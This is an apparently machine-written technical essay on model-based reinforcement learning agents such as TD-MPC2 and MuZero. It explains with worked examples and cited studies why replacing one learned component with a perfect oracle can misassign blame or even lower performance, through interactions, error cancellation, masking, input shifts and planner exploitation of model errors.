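# Why a perfect component can make a learned agent worse, and how ablations can still assign blame

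## The parts of a model-based agent and the logic of swapping one out

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards how to act. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, and it chooses actions by comparing predicted futures. Researchers have built such agents for board games, video games and simulated robots. Most have several learned parts, including one that predicts the next situation and another that estimates how good a situation is.

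When such an agent does badly, its designers want to know which part to repair. A common test replaces one learned part with a perfect version, leaves everything else alone and measures the change in score. This change is often an unreliable measure of how much the learned part's errors were hurting the agent, and a perfect part can even lower the score, because the result also depends on what the parts pass to one another during a decision. A twenty-point gain from perfect predictions therefore doesn't establish that bad predictions were lowering the score by twenty points.

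### From observation to action

The environment is always in some state. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward. The agent usually gets only a partial observation of the state, such as a camera image, and has to infer the rest (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*). The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards normally counting for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from time $t$ is $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, and the agent's task is to make the expected return large.

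TD-MPC2, a 2024 agent for simulated robots that several later systems build on, is a convenient example. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) lists its five learned parts. An encoder turns the observation into a latent state $z$, a vector of numbers that the other parts work with. The dynamics model $d(z,a)$ takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The reward model $R(z,a)$ predicts the immediate reward, while the value function $Q(z,a)$ estimates the whole return from that point on. The policy prior $\pi(z)$ proposes a plausible action without any search. The planner, which runs on top of these parts, is a search procedure that in TD-MPC2 has no learned weights of its own. The planner and the four parts that work on latent states are the agent's components, which a researcher can replace one at a time.

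Suppose the robot has just received a new observation. The encoder turns it into $z_t$. The policy prior proposes an action, the dynamics model predicts where that action leads, the policy prior proposes another action for the predicted state, and so on for $H$ steps. Random variation gives the planner many such plans, and it scores each one as

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(z_{t+h},a_{t+h}) \;+\; \gamma^H Q(z_{t+H},a_{t+H}),$$

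the predicted reward along the way plus the estimated return from the last predicted state. After a few rounds of refinement the agent executes only the first action of the winning plan, and the procedure starts over from the next observation.

In TD-MPC2 the horizon $H$ is three, so the value function estimates the return beyond the third step. The planner scores 512 three-step plans in each of six rounds, or 9,216 evaluations of the learned model per executed action. Spieler and Behnke replace this search with one that improves a handful of plans by gradient ascent and needs 15 evaluations. With either planner, most of the predicted futures used to choose an action never happen, so no observation corrects them.

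*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) analyzes MuZero, a game-playing agent with the same kinds of component but a different planner. The planner builds a tree of imagined states, using the policy prior to guide which branches it searches and the value function to score each new leaf. MuZero's dynamics model is trained only to make the rewards, values and policies computed from its imagined states match their targets, not to predict observations or states themselves.

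### What a component learned from, and what it receives

Each component learns from one set of inputs during training and receives a different set when the agent plans. The two sets compare as follows for an agent like TD-MPC2.

| Component | What it learned from | What it receives during planning |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Recorded actions and the states that followed them | Imagined states, paired with actions the agent may never take |
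| Reward model | The rewards in the same records | The same imagined pairs |
| Value function | Recorded experience, with targets built partly from its own estimates | The last imagined state of each plan |
| Policy prior | Recorded states, scored by the value function | Imagined states along a plan |
| Planner | Nothing; it is a fixed search procedure | The outputs of all the others |

A component's query distribution is the distribution of inputs it receives while the agent plans or learns. Other components determine this distribution. The dynamics model controls which states reach the value function, and the planner controls which actions reach the dynamics model.

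A planning study by Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026), *Modeling What Changes*, shows most clearly how badly the two columns can disagree. Their planner had to push a block across a table to a goal. It succeeded every time with the true simulator and never with either of two learned dynamics models, while random actions succeeded 15% of the time. The models had learned mostly from scripted pushes, and the planner tried approaches that the scripts did not contain. One model predicted 5 to 10 centimetres of motion without contact, and the other predicted no motion. New input features and more varied training data raised the planner's success rate with the second model to 23%, which is not significantly better than random, and left it at zero with the first. The same concern appears in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), where models learn from expert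 trajectories and the planner drifts away from them because its objective does not reward staying close.

Value functions have a further difficulty because they are trained by bootstrapping, which means that the target for one estimate contains another estimate. In TD-MPC2, the target for the value of a state is the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, where the policy prior chooses the action. But the planner gathers the data. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that the value function therefore has to estimate returns for actions the data seldom contain, and that the planner seldom collects the data that would reveal the errors. They compared the estimates with measured returns in agents with no component swapped, and found errors of 15% on a simple hopping task, 231% on a trotting dog and 2,159% on a running humanoid with 61 action dimensions.

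A value function can still be useful on states it did not learn from. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a value function that had learned only from states an agent reached in a text game of household chores, and applied it to the outcomes of actions the agent had not taken. It ranked 57% of 195 pairs of alternative actions correctly, which is not much better than chance. Among the 12 pairs in which one action had always led to success and the other never had, it ranked 11 correctly.

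### Oracles and swaps

In ordinary software, an engineer can often assign blame without replacing anything. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of a tax program that calculates deductions incorrectly, where an engineer can check whether each routine gave the right output for its input. Learned components have no specification to check against. People expect them to be wrong some of the time, and a neighbouring component may have learned to compensate for their errors. An engineer can instead replace a component and see how the final score changes, which requires no specification.

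An oracle is a perfect version of a component. For a dynamics model, it is usually the environment's own simulator. For a value function, it would give the true return from any state, which also requires specifying how the agent acts afterwards. Oracles are harder to obtain outside games and simulators. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses them to diagnose agents that navigate buildings by verbal instructions. Its planning oracle is a near-optimal route, and its perception oracle is a set of correct room and object labels. The paper concedes that both depend on an expert source and that moving the method out of simulation is not trivial.

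An oracle may also give the agent extra information, not just more accurate predictions. When Gao and colleagues let their agent choose among candidate actions by the value of each next state, it succeeded in 66.4% of games with predicted next states and 70.4% with true ones. But the true states came with an updated list of available actions. With the true observation and the old list, success fell to 65.3%, eliminating the oracle's advantage. Hamrick and colleagues similarly warn that the simulator for the video game Ms. Pacman contains the moment when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent cannot see on the screen.

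The oracle simulator is perfect with respect to the environment, but the other components may have adapted to something else. In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) train the encoder, dynamics model and value function together and require only that a predicted state have the right value. They also trained a version whose predicted latent states had to match the real ones. Its prediction error was one to eight orders of magnitude lower, yet its success rate improved on none of the four datasets and fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on one and from 79.2% to zero on another. The drop to zero is weaker evidence, because the encoder there had collapsed into a latent state so trivial that predicting it was easy. Conversely, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes agents that scored highly while policy and model trained together, although their models often produced wrong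 rollouts when the researchers froze them and used them alone.

A frozen swap replaces one component with an oracle and leaves the other components as they were trained. A retrained swap also trains the other components again to work with the oracle. The frozen swap measures the oracle's effect on the existing agent, while the retrained swap measures its effect once the other components have adapted to it, and the two results can differ greatly.

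Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, ran a frozen swap on a planner that works from camera images. They replaced the learned dynamics model with the true environment and kept the encoder, the scoring rule and the search budget. Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on a block-pushing task. On a task of moving through a doorway it fell from 87.7% to 85.5%, a difference of about 13 episodes in 600, which is too small to show harm. The doorway task saw no gain because perfect predictions do not help when all the candidate plans are bad: in 86 of the 87 failed episodes, neither of the two recorded rounds of planning ended with a candidate plan that reached the goal. The swap therefore served its purpose by moving suspicion from the dynamics model to the planner. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses the same logic without a perfect component. It freezes the encoder and dynamics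 model while value functions and planners train, so differences in performance must come from how the agent scores and improves its plans.

### Single gains, joint gains and the interaction

Let $J(m,v)$ be the score of an agent that plans with dynamics model $m$ and value function $v$, everything else held fixed. The environment determines this score, whatever the components predicted. Write $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ for the learned versions and $m^*$ and $v^*$ for the oracles. The two single-swap gains are

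$$\Delta_m = J(m^*,\hat v)-J(\hat m,\hat v), \qquad \Delta_v = J(\hat m,v^*)-J(\hat m,\hat v),$$

and the interaction is whatever the joint repair yields beyond their sum:

$$I = \big[J(m^*,v^*)-J(\hat m,\hat v)\big]-\Delta_m-\Delta_v .$$

To speak of shares of the blame is to assume that $I=0$. If the joint repair gains 10 points and the single repairs gain 7 and 3, the dynamics model accounts for 70% of the shortfall, and it makes no difference which repair comes first. With a nonzero interaction, the order matters. Someone who repairs the dynamics first will credit the extra points to the value function, and someone who starts with the value function will credit them to the dynamics. (The Shapley value, an average over the possible orders, is one way to settle the dispute.)

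Sometimes the assumption is nearly true. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, applied the method to an image-captioning system with three learned parts in a row: a detector that lists objects, a language model that writes candidate captions and a ranker that picks one. Crowdworkers corrected the output of one part, and the rest of the system ran on the correction. Satisfactory captions rose from 57.8% to 68.0% with a corrected detector, 59.3% with a corrected language model and 73.6% with a corrected ranker. Those gains sum to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points gained by correcting all three. But a correction could still make the caption for a single image worse. For one image, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model, which assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, added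 a nonexistent person to wear them.

There is also a theoretical result that can look like support for adding up errors. Lin and colleagues adapt a bound on how far a planning agent falls short of the best possible return in the long run:

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[\,C(\epsilon_m)+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\frac{\gamma^H(1+\gamma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_v\right].$$

Here $\epsilon_m$ is the largest error of the dynamics model, $\epsilon_v$ the largest error of the value function over all states, $\epsilon_p$ the planner's own suboptimality, and $C$ a term proportional to $\epsilon_m$. The errors enter separately, and the paper describes their influence as decoupled. But this is only an upper bound on the shortfall, so setting $\epsilon_m$ to zero lowers the bound but can still increase the actual shortfall.

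In working systems, a component's contribution can depend on which other components are present. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) studies a robot controller with several added components, one of which trains the value function on rewards from several steps instead of one. Adding this component to the basic controller helped in a targeted comparison, but removing it from the full controller did not lower the mean score on a hurdle task.

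### Three plans

For example, suppose an agent must choose among plans A, B and C, which actually end in states x, y and z. Those states are worth 10, 6 and 2, and there is no reward along the way. The learned dynamics model is right about B but predicts that A ends in w, worth 5, and that C ends in u, worth 4. The learned value function is correct at w, u, x and y, where it had training data. Its training data did not include z, and it gives z a value of 15.

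| Dynamics model | Value function | Estimates for A, B, C | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 5, 6, 4 | B | 6 |
| Perfect | Learned | 10, 6, 15 | C | 2 |
| Learned | Perfect | 5, 6, 4 | B | 6 |
| Perfect | Perfect | 10, 6, 2 | A | 10 |

Perfect dynamics alone lowers the agent's score by 4 points, so $\Delta_m=-4$. Perfect values alone leave the score unchanged, so $\Delta_v=0$. Using both raises it by 4, so the interaction is $4-(-4)-0=+8$, twice the gain that a researcher would be trying to divide between the components. If the researcher read the single swaps as shares of the blame, neither component would appear to be at fault, even though replacing both raises the score from 6 to 10, the best available.

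The dynamics model is plainly at fault, since its error about plan A hides the best outcome. But replacing it spoils the test by changing the value function's query distribution. With learned dynamics, the value function receives w, y and u; with perfect dynamics, it receives x, y and z. This is a substitution-induced shift, in which replacing one component changes the inputs of another. The new query at x does no harm because the value function had learned about x, but the new query at z causes the failure because the value function is wrong there. The query distribution also explains the zero for perfect values. The learned value function's only error was at z, and the learned dynamics model never sent it that state.

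This result depends on a single output outside the training data, the value function's estimate for z. If that estimate had been 9, it would still have been badly wrong, but the planner with perfect dynamics would have chosen A. The gains would then have been +4 and 0, the interaction would have been zero, and the usual reading would have been correct. The two cases can't be told apart from the learned agent's own behaviour, since it picks B and scores 6 in both.

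Retraining the agent after the swap could also give a different answer. An agent that acts on plan C lands in z, collects 2, and can use that experience to lower its value estimate for z. Once that estimate falls below 10, the planner switches to A, and perfect dynamics is worth +4. A researcher could get the same result without retraining by never querying the value function at z or by correcting its estimate there.

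## Why errors fail to add up even when no component sees new inputs

In the three-plan example, perfect dynamics lowered the score because the planner began to query the value function at a state it had never been trained on. Preventing such queries is not enough to let a researcher read the single-swap gains as shares of the blame. The gains can fail to add up even when every component receives the same inputs before and after the swap, because the score depends on which plan the agent chooses, and that choice depends on all the errors in combination.

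### Choosing the best of 100 plans

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans. Its estimate of each plan's value is the true value plus an error from the dynamics model and an error from the value function. All three terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. To rule out substitution-induced shift, assume the value function makes the same error on a plan whichever dynamics model the agent uses. Replacing a component with an oracle then sets that component's error to zero and leaves the other error unchanged.

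The planner executes the plan with the highest estimate. The largest of 100 independent normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the total error has variance $\sigma^2$, the estimates have variance $1+\sigma^2$, so the winning estimate averages $2.51\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. Only a fraction $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ of that is true value, and the rest is error that happened to favour the plan. The chosen plan's expected true value is therefore

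$$J=\frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

| Dynamics model | Value function | Variance of total error | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 2 | 1.45 |
| Perfect | Learned | 1 | 1.77 |
| Learned | Perfect | 1 | 1.77 |
| Perfect | Perfect | 0 | 2.51 |

Before rounding, each swap alone gains 0.33 and the two together gain 1.06. The interaction between the swaps accounts for the remaining 0.41, or 39% of the total gain. A researcher who repairs one component at a time would credit 0.33 to the first and 0.73 to the second, although the two are equally bad.

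The errors themselves add up here. The mean squared error of the estimates falls from 2 to 1 with either repair and to 0 with both. But the score doesn't change in proportion to that error. Starting from perfect estimates, one unit of error variance lowers the agent's score by 0.73, and a second unit lowers it by only another 0.33 because the ranking of plans is already noisy. Either repair alone therefore raises the score by only 0.33.

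### Errors that cancel

If the two errors have correlation $\rho$, their sum has variance $2+2\rho$, so the learned agent scores $2.51/\sqrt{3+2\rho}$. A single swap leaves one error with variance 1, so the score after the swap is 1.77 whatever the value of $\rho$.

| Correlation of the errors | Score with both errors | Gain from fixing either one | Gain from fixing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | +0.52 | +1.25 |
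| 0 | 1.45 | +0.33 | +1.06 |
| −0.5 | 1.77 | 0 | +0.73 |
| −0.8 | 2.12 | −0.35 | +0.39 |
| −1 | 2.51 | −0.73 | 0 |

When the two components' errors have a correlation of −0.5, fixing either component changes nothing, and below −0.5 it does harm. At −1, the agent chooses perfectly with two bad components, and making either one perfect makes its choices worse. This happens through cancellation, where one component's error offsets the other's, so removing one error leaves nothing to offset the other.

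When designers train two components together and penalize only the error in their combined output, training can reduce that error by making each component more accurate or by making their errors cancel. This could happen in Hu and Xu's agent, because its training required only that a predicted state have the right value.

In *From Outcomes to Components*, Ye and Hu (2026) give a clean example from outside reinforcement learning. They asked language models to repair corrupted databases and traffic simulations. Each repair consisted of a set of records to change and an update to apply to them. For every repair, they ran all four pairings of the proposed or correct records with the proposed or correct update, each from the same corrupted state. The language model wrote its repair once and did not respond to any of the substitutions, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the results.

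In 17 of 108 database repairs, replacing the proposed update with the correct one made the outcome worse. All 17 repairs had selected healthy records. For example, suppose a fault halves ten values that should each be 1, and the proposed repair multiplies those ten and five healthy values by 1.2. The total squared error falls from 2.5 to 1.8. The correct update doubles all fifteen values, which fixes the ten faulty ones but ruins the five healthy ones, so the error rises to 5. The proposed update was too small, but this limited the damage from selecting healthy values. How often the correct update made the outcome worse varied sharply between models, and the 108 repairs cover only six underlying faults, so the experiment is better evidence that errors can cancel than of how often they do.

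### Repairs that another fault hides

Masking occurs when a fault in one component hides the benefit of repairing another, and it can happen even when the errors don't offset each other. Suppose a task succeeds only if two components both answer correctly, and each is wrong on 10% of tasks. If they never fail on the same task, 20% of tasks fail, and repairing each component lowers the failure rate by 10 percentage points, so the gains add up. If they always fail on the same tasks, only 10% of tasks fail, and repairing one component has no benefit until the other is repaired too.

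*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a general form of this result for training labels that combine a model's answers to smaller problems. The components' errors can cause wrong labels no more often than the sum of their error rates, but the actual rate depends on how the errors overlap and whether the combination masks any of them. Some errors remain even with perfect components. For instance, one way to find the longest run of repeated items in a sequence is to find the longest run in each half and keep the longer one. This gives the wrong answer when the longest run crosses the middle, even if the answer for each half is correct.

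Ye and Hu found strong masking in their traffic task, where a model had to work out from road counts which trips had the wrong volume and by how much to rescale them. They examined 54 repairs that covered few of the possible trips. Applying the model's rescaling to the correct trips achieved 79.4% of the reference repair's improvement, while keeping the model's chosen trips and searching for the best rescaling achieved 43.7%. Many of the model's rescalings were useful, but it had failed to select the trips that needed them.

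The captioning system of Nushi and colleagues also shows masking, even though the gains from repairing its three components nearly added up. Its detector lists objects and activities. Correcting the objects raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, but correcting the activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. Nushi and colleagues blame the language model, which sometimes could not build a sensible sentence around a correct activity and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". Repairing the ranker could help only so much, because just 80.8% of images had a satisfactory caption among the ten candidates that workers reranked. Repairing all three components raised the share to 86.9%, so part of the joint gain came from images that reranking alone could not have fixed. However, these results don't separate masking from the effect of unfamiliar inputs, because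 each correction to the detector changed the word list that the language model received.

Because of masking, a component may still be at fault even if replacing it brings no improvement. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) records such a result as unresolved whenever a later component could have hidden the repair.

The interaction can also be negative, which means that the gains from making each repair alone sum to more than the gain from making both. This happens when either repair alone would nearly fix the problem. In one case that Kästner and colleagues retell, the captioning system described a picture as a blender sitting on top of a cake. The detector had listed a nonexistent blender with a confidence of 0.57, the language model had ranked the sentence 108th of 500, and the ranker had chosen it anyway. Either a better detector or a better ranker could have prevented that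 caption, so a researcher who tested them separately could count the same corrected caption twice.

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured a large effect of this kind. The study split mathematics problems into stages, each a separate call to a language model that saw only the previous stage's output. With gemma-3-12B, accuracy was 36.5 points lower than when every stage saw the original problem if one stage passed on a list of quantities without the relationships between them. Restoring the relationships reduced this loss to 7.0 points, writing prose instead of a list reduced it to 11.5, and doing both reduced it to 4.5. The single repairs gain 29.5 and 25.0 points, while the joint repair gains 32.0. Measured against the joint gain, these would assign 92% of the blame to the missing relationships and 78% to the list format. This model is an extreme case, as the average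 interaction across nine models is 5.5 points.

The same experiments show that a repair can fail because of where it is made. In a pipeline that lost information between two particular stages, showing the original problem to the stage after the loss recovered 23.5 of a possible 25.0 points with gemma-3-12B. Showing it to the stage before the loss lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The early repair did harm with all seven models on one benchmark and with three of seven on another. The next handover discarded the extra information, so masking explains why the early repair didn't help, but not why it did harm. Changed inputs may have caused the harm, since every later stage ran again on different text.

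### Why a sum of error terms does not divide the loss

The bound in the previous section gives each component's error its own term, which makes it tempting to treat the terms as shares. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, prove a closely related bound for an agent that plans $H$ steps ahead and then consults a value function:

$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[\,C+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^H\epsilon_v\right],\qquad C=\epsilon_m\left[H\gamma^H V_{\max}+R_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}t\,\gamma^t\right].$$

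The value error $\epsilon_v$ and the planner's error $\epsilon_p$ are defined as in the earlier bound, while $R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are limits on the rewards and on the value function's output. The model error $\epsilon_m$ is the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, where total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event.

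The proof compares the optimal plan with the plan the agent chooses, replacing the true value at the end of each with the learned estimate. Each replacement can add an error of up to $\gamma^H\epsilon_v$, so the bound contains twice that amount. The errors reach this total only if the value function underestimates the end of the optimal plan by $\epsilon_v$ and overestimates the end of the chosen plan by $\epsilon_v$. If it errs in the same direction by the same amount on both, the plans' ranking does not change and the agent loses nothing.

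The proof treats the dynamics model in the same way. The model's contribution starts as the difference between two signed errors, one for each plan, and the proof replaces that difference with twice the larger absolute error. After this step, a model error and a value error both count in full, even if they offset each other. The resulting sum adds worst cases that may never occur together. Even this sum doesn't completely separate the components, because $V_{\max}$ multiplies the model error, so a mispredicted final state can do more harm when the value function's outputs span a wider range.

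For example, suppose an agent chooses between plan A, worth 10 points, and plan B, worth 6, and its estimate for B is correct. If the dynamics model is wrong by at most $\epsilon_m$ on any plan and the value function by at most $\epsilon_v$, both now measured in points, the agent can lose at most $2(\epsilon_m+\epsilon_v)$ by choosing the wrong plan.

| Model error on A | Value error on A | Estimate for A | Choice | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
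|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | 4 | B | 12 | 4 |
| 0 | −3 | 7 | A | 6 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | 7 | A | 6 | 0 |
| −5 | +5 | 10 | A | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | +5 | 15 | A | 10 | 0 |
| −5 | 0 | 5 | B | 10 | 4 |

In the top three rows, either repair alone recovers the whole loss, so the gains from the two separate repairs sum to twice the gain from making both. In the bottom three rows, a perfect value function halves the bound but raises the loss from 0 to 4. The bound holds in every row, and its two terms add up exactly.

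Such bounds are still useful for comparing guarantees. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound multiplies the value error by 198 for an agent that looks one step ahead and by 65 for an agent that looks three steps ahead. Sikchi and colleagues use this comparison to argue that longer lookahead helps when value errors are the larger problem. Their agent also learned from less data than the algorithm that supplied its value function. This conclusion about agent design doesn't require knowing which component caused a given loss.

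### When a better part harms a retrained system

In all these examples the other components stayed as they were. One might expect retraining to remove the harm, because the other components could then learn to use the improved part. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, show that it need not. They consider an upstream model $f$ whose output goes to a downstream model $g$, and they split the downstream model's excess loss into three terms:

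$$L(g\circ f)-L^*=\underbrace{L(g^\dagger\circ f)-L^*}_{\text{upstream error}}+\underbrace{L(g_{\mathcal H}\circ f)-L(g^\dagger\circ f)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{L(g\circ f)-L(g_{\mathcal H}\circ f)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Here $L^*$ is the lowest achievable loss, $g^\dagger$ is the best possible downstream model for this $f$, and $g_{\mathcal H}$ is the best downstream model of the permitted type. The upstream error is the loss that no downstream model could avoid. The approximation error arises when the permitted type is too simple. The estimation error arises when training falls short of the best permitted model, for instance because data are scarce.

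The three terms in this equation sum exactly to the actual loss, but $f$ appears in all of them, so a better upstream model can increase any of them. In one of the paper's illustrations, the upstream model places points on a plane and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. More accurate positions make the classes harder to separate this way, and the downstream model does worse even after retraining. In another, two upstream models make errors in opposite places, and the downstream model combines their outputs into perfect predictions. Replacing one upstream model with an error-free one removes information that the downstream model needed, and retraining cannot restore it.

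Wu and colleagues also tested a system for detecting cars and pedestrians from a pair of cameras. Its upstream model estimates disparity, the offset between an object's positions in the two images, which is larger for nearby objects. They trained new detectors for a baseline version of this model, for a version with lower disparity error, and for perfect disparity.

| Disparity model | Disparity error | Car detection, Point-RCNN | Car detection, Frustum PointNet |
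|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.28 | 39.91 | 33.64 |
| Improved | 1.21 | 38.75 | 32.78 |
| Perfect | 0 | 68.06 | 55.46 |

Both car detectors scored about one point lower in average precision (higher is better) with the improved disparity model, but much higher with a perfect one. The drops are small, and the paper gives one figure for each system with no measure of variation, but the disparity errors suggest a likely cause. The improved model had a lower average error, but its error fell only within 20 metres, from 1.32 to 1.21, and rose beyond that, where most of the cars were.

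Pedestrian detection needs a different explanation. With the better disparity model, Point-RCNN's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, even though Wu and colleagues scored it only on pedestrians within 20 metres, where disparity had improved. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier, and this seems to have impaired what it learned about nearby ones. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the better disparity model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

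An oracle swap therefore measures the effect of making a component perfect. The next available improvement can have a different effect, even one of the opposite sign. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, report the same pattern in a customer-service agent with four language-model modules. When they replaced each module's output in turn with a stronger model's answer, their failure index (lower is better) fell most for the router, which chooses the tool to call. Yet adding five worked corrections to the router's prompt raised the index by 0.243 with one underlying model and by 0.683 with another, and left it almost unchanged with a third. Supplying the correct tool choice directly lowered it by about 2 in the two models where they tried it.

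Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules had adapted to the router's usual mistakes, so partly correcting those mistakes made the final responses worse. Their evidence is indirect. Correcting an earlier module changed the responses by almost the same amount but improved them, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the harm. But the later modules did receive new inputs, and the five examples may have made the router itself worse. Wu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that harm can occur without unfamiliar inputs, because their detectors had trained on the new disparity estimates.

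### Systems whose gains nearly add up

Many systems are close to additive. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language-model agent, including tool use, reflection and step-by-step reasoning. On a question-answering benchmark, a statistical model that gave each addition a fixed effect explained 91.6% of the variation in scores. Including interactions between pairs made the model worse at predicting combinations left out of the fit. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) also found that an additive model described a document-retrieval system well, apart from one pair of features that seemed redundant with each other.

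A model that fits well overall can still make wrong predictions about particular components. In Liu's experiment, tool use accounted for most of the variation, raising the average score from 0.043 to 0.204. The smaller effects did not add up. Across ten repetitions, an agent with tools alone scored 0.233. Adding reasoning lowered this by 0.018 and adding reflection lowered it by 0.040, but adding both lowered it by only 0.013. Of these three changes, only the loss from reflection alone is statistically significant. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found a small overall interaction between two components of a retrieval system, yet ten of the twenty combinations missed the additive prediction by at least 0.02. The largest miss was 0.05, a quarter of the range of scores.

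The interaction also depends on the size of the repair. In the best-of-100 example with independent errors, removing a tenth of each error's variance instead of all of it reduces the interaction from 39% of the joint gain to less than 3%. The gains from small repairs nearly add up because the score changes almost linearly for small changes in the errors, whereas an oracle makes the largest repair possible. Evidence that ordinary upgrades combine additively therefore doesn't show that oracle swaps will.

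Small changes can also interact strongly when each depends on the other. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes a two-part revision to the software around a coding agent. The agent's reliability score was 69.9 before the revision, 69.1 with only one part, 68.0 with only the other, and 72.6 with both. The interaction is 5.4 points, twice the gain from both parts together, although individual differences this small could partly be noise.

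## How planners find and use the errors of a learned model

How much a model's errors reduce an agent's performance depends partly on how the agent searches. The plan with the highest predicted return may be good, or the model may overestimate its return, and the prediction alone isn't enough to tell which. Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner or policy chooses actions because a learned model wrongly predicts that they will do well.

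### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a model's estimates $\hat J_i$ of the returns $J_i$ are unbiased, so that the error for any single plan averages to zero. The highest estimate is still too high on average, because

$$\mathbb E\big[\max_i \hat J_i\big]\;\ge\;\max_i \mathbb E\big[\hat J_i\big]=\max_i J_i .$$

The highest estimate is never below the estimate for the truly best plan, and it is higher whenever an error puts another plan first. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this the optimizer's curse. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) note in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* that it also affects agents that learn only from recorded data. However well such an agent evaluates a single policy, its estimate for the best of many policies is biased upwards, and only deliberately pessimistic estimates can reduce the bias.

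Comparing more plans inflates the winning estimate more, but it lowers the true return only for some kinds of error. The table compares two models. The first has the independent, normally distributed errors of the best-of-100 example. The second is exactly right except about duds, which are worth 0 but get an estimate of 10. Each plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a dud.

| Plans compared | Normal errors: predicted | Normal errors: actual | Rare errors: predicted | Rare errors: actual |
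|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.89 | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 4.34 | 1.45 | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.61 | 1.87 | 7.51 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

With normal errors, more search keeps helping, even though the planner's predictions become increasingly inflated. With rare errors, the score rises at first and then collapses, because a large enough search almost always includes a dud. Yet the model with rare errors has a mean squared error of 0.1, a twentieth of the other model's.

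*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows this kind of inflation growing in a planner that guides a simulated ant robot through a maze from camera images. The planner improves its plans by gradient descent on the predicted distance to a goal. At 720 saved moments, the researchers ran the plans in the simulator after different numbers of gradient steps. The first 10 steps reduced the true error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. Optimism, the true error minus the predicted error, nearly doubled over the search, from 8.6 to 16.7.

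The gradient explains why. If $\epsilon(a)$ is the model's optimism about plan $a$, the predicted cost is $C_{\text{pred}}(a)=C_{\text{true}}(a)-\epsilon(a)$, and each update moves the plan in the direction

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a)=-\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a)+\nabla\epsilon(a).$$

The planner can therefore lower the predicted cost by lowering the true cost or by raising the optimism. It can still raise the optimism after the true cost stops falling.

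The same frozen model was much more reliable on plans that did not come from this search. At 300 saved moments, Liu and colleagues executed eight plans from each of three sources and compared the model's ranking of the plans with the real ranking.

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with real outcomes | Mean optimism | True error of the plan the model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions from similar situations | 0.41 | 1.9 | 30.1 |
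| A network that proposes plans for the current goal | 0.28 | 1.2 | 23.0 |
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 17.4 | 24.3 |

The model ranked the search's own plans no better than chance. Eight optimized plans may be harder to rank because they are more alike than eight recorded ones, but that doesn't explain the ninefold rise in optimism. The model ranked recorded actions most accurately, but even the ones it ranked highest performed poorly because recorded actions did not depend on the current goal.

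### Why held-out error misses the problem

Designers usually judge a dynamics model by its average prediction error on recordings that they held back from training. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove that a planner's loss depends on a different quantity. Let $D(u)$ be the true cost of plan $u$ and $\hat D(u)$ its predicted cost. The planner chooses the plan $\hat u$ with the lowest predicted cost, while $u^\star$ is truly the cheapest. If $g$ is the largest gap $|\hat D(u)-D(u)|$ among all the plans considered, then

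$$D(\hat u)\;\le\;\hat D(\hat u)+g\;\le\;\hat D(u^\star)+g\;\le\;D(u^\star)+2g .$$

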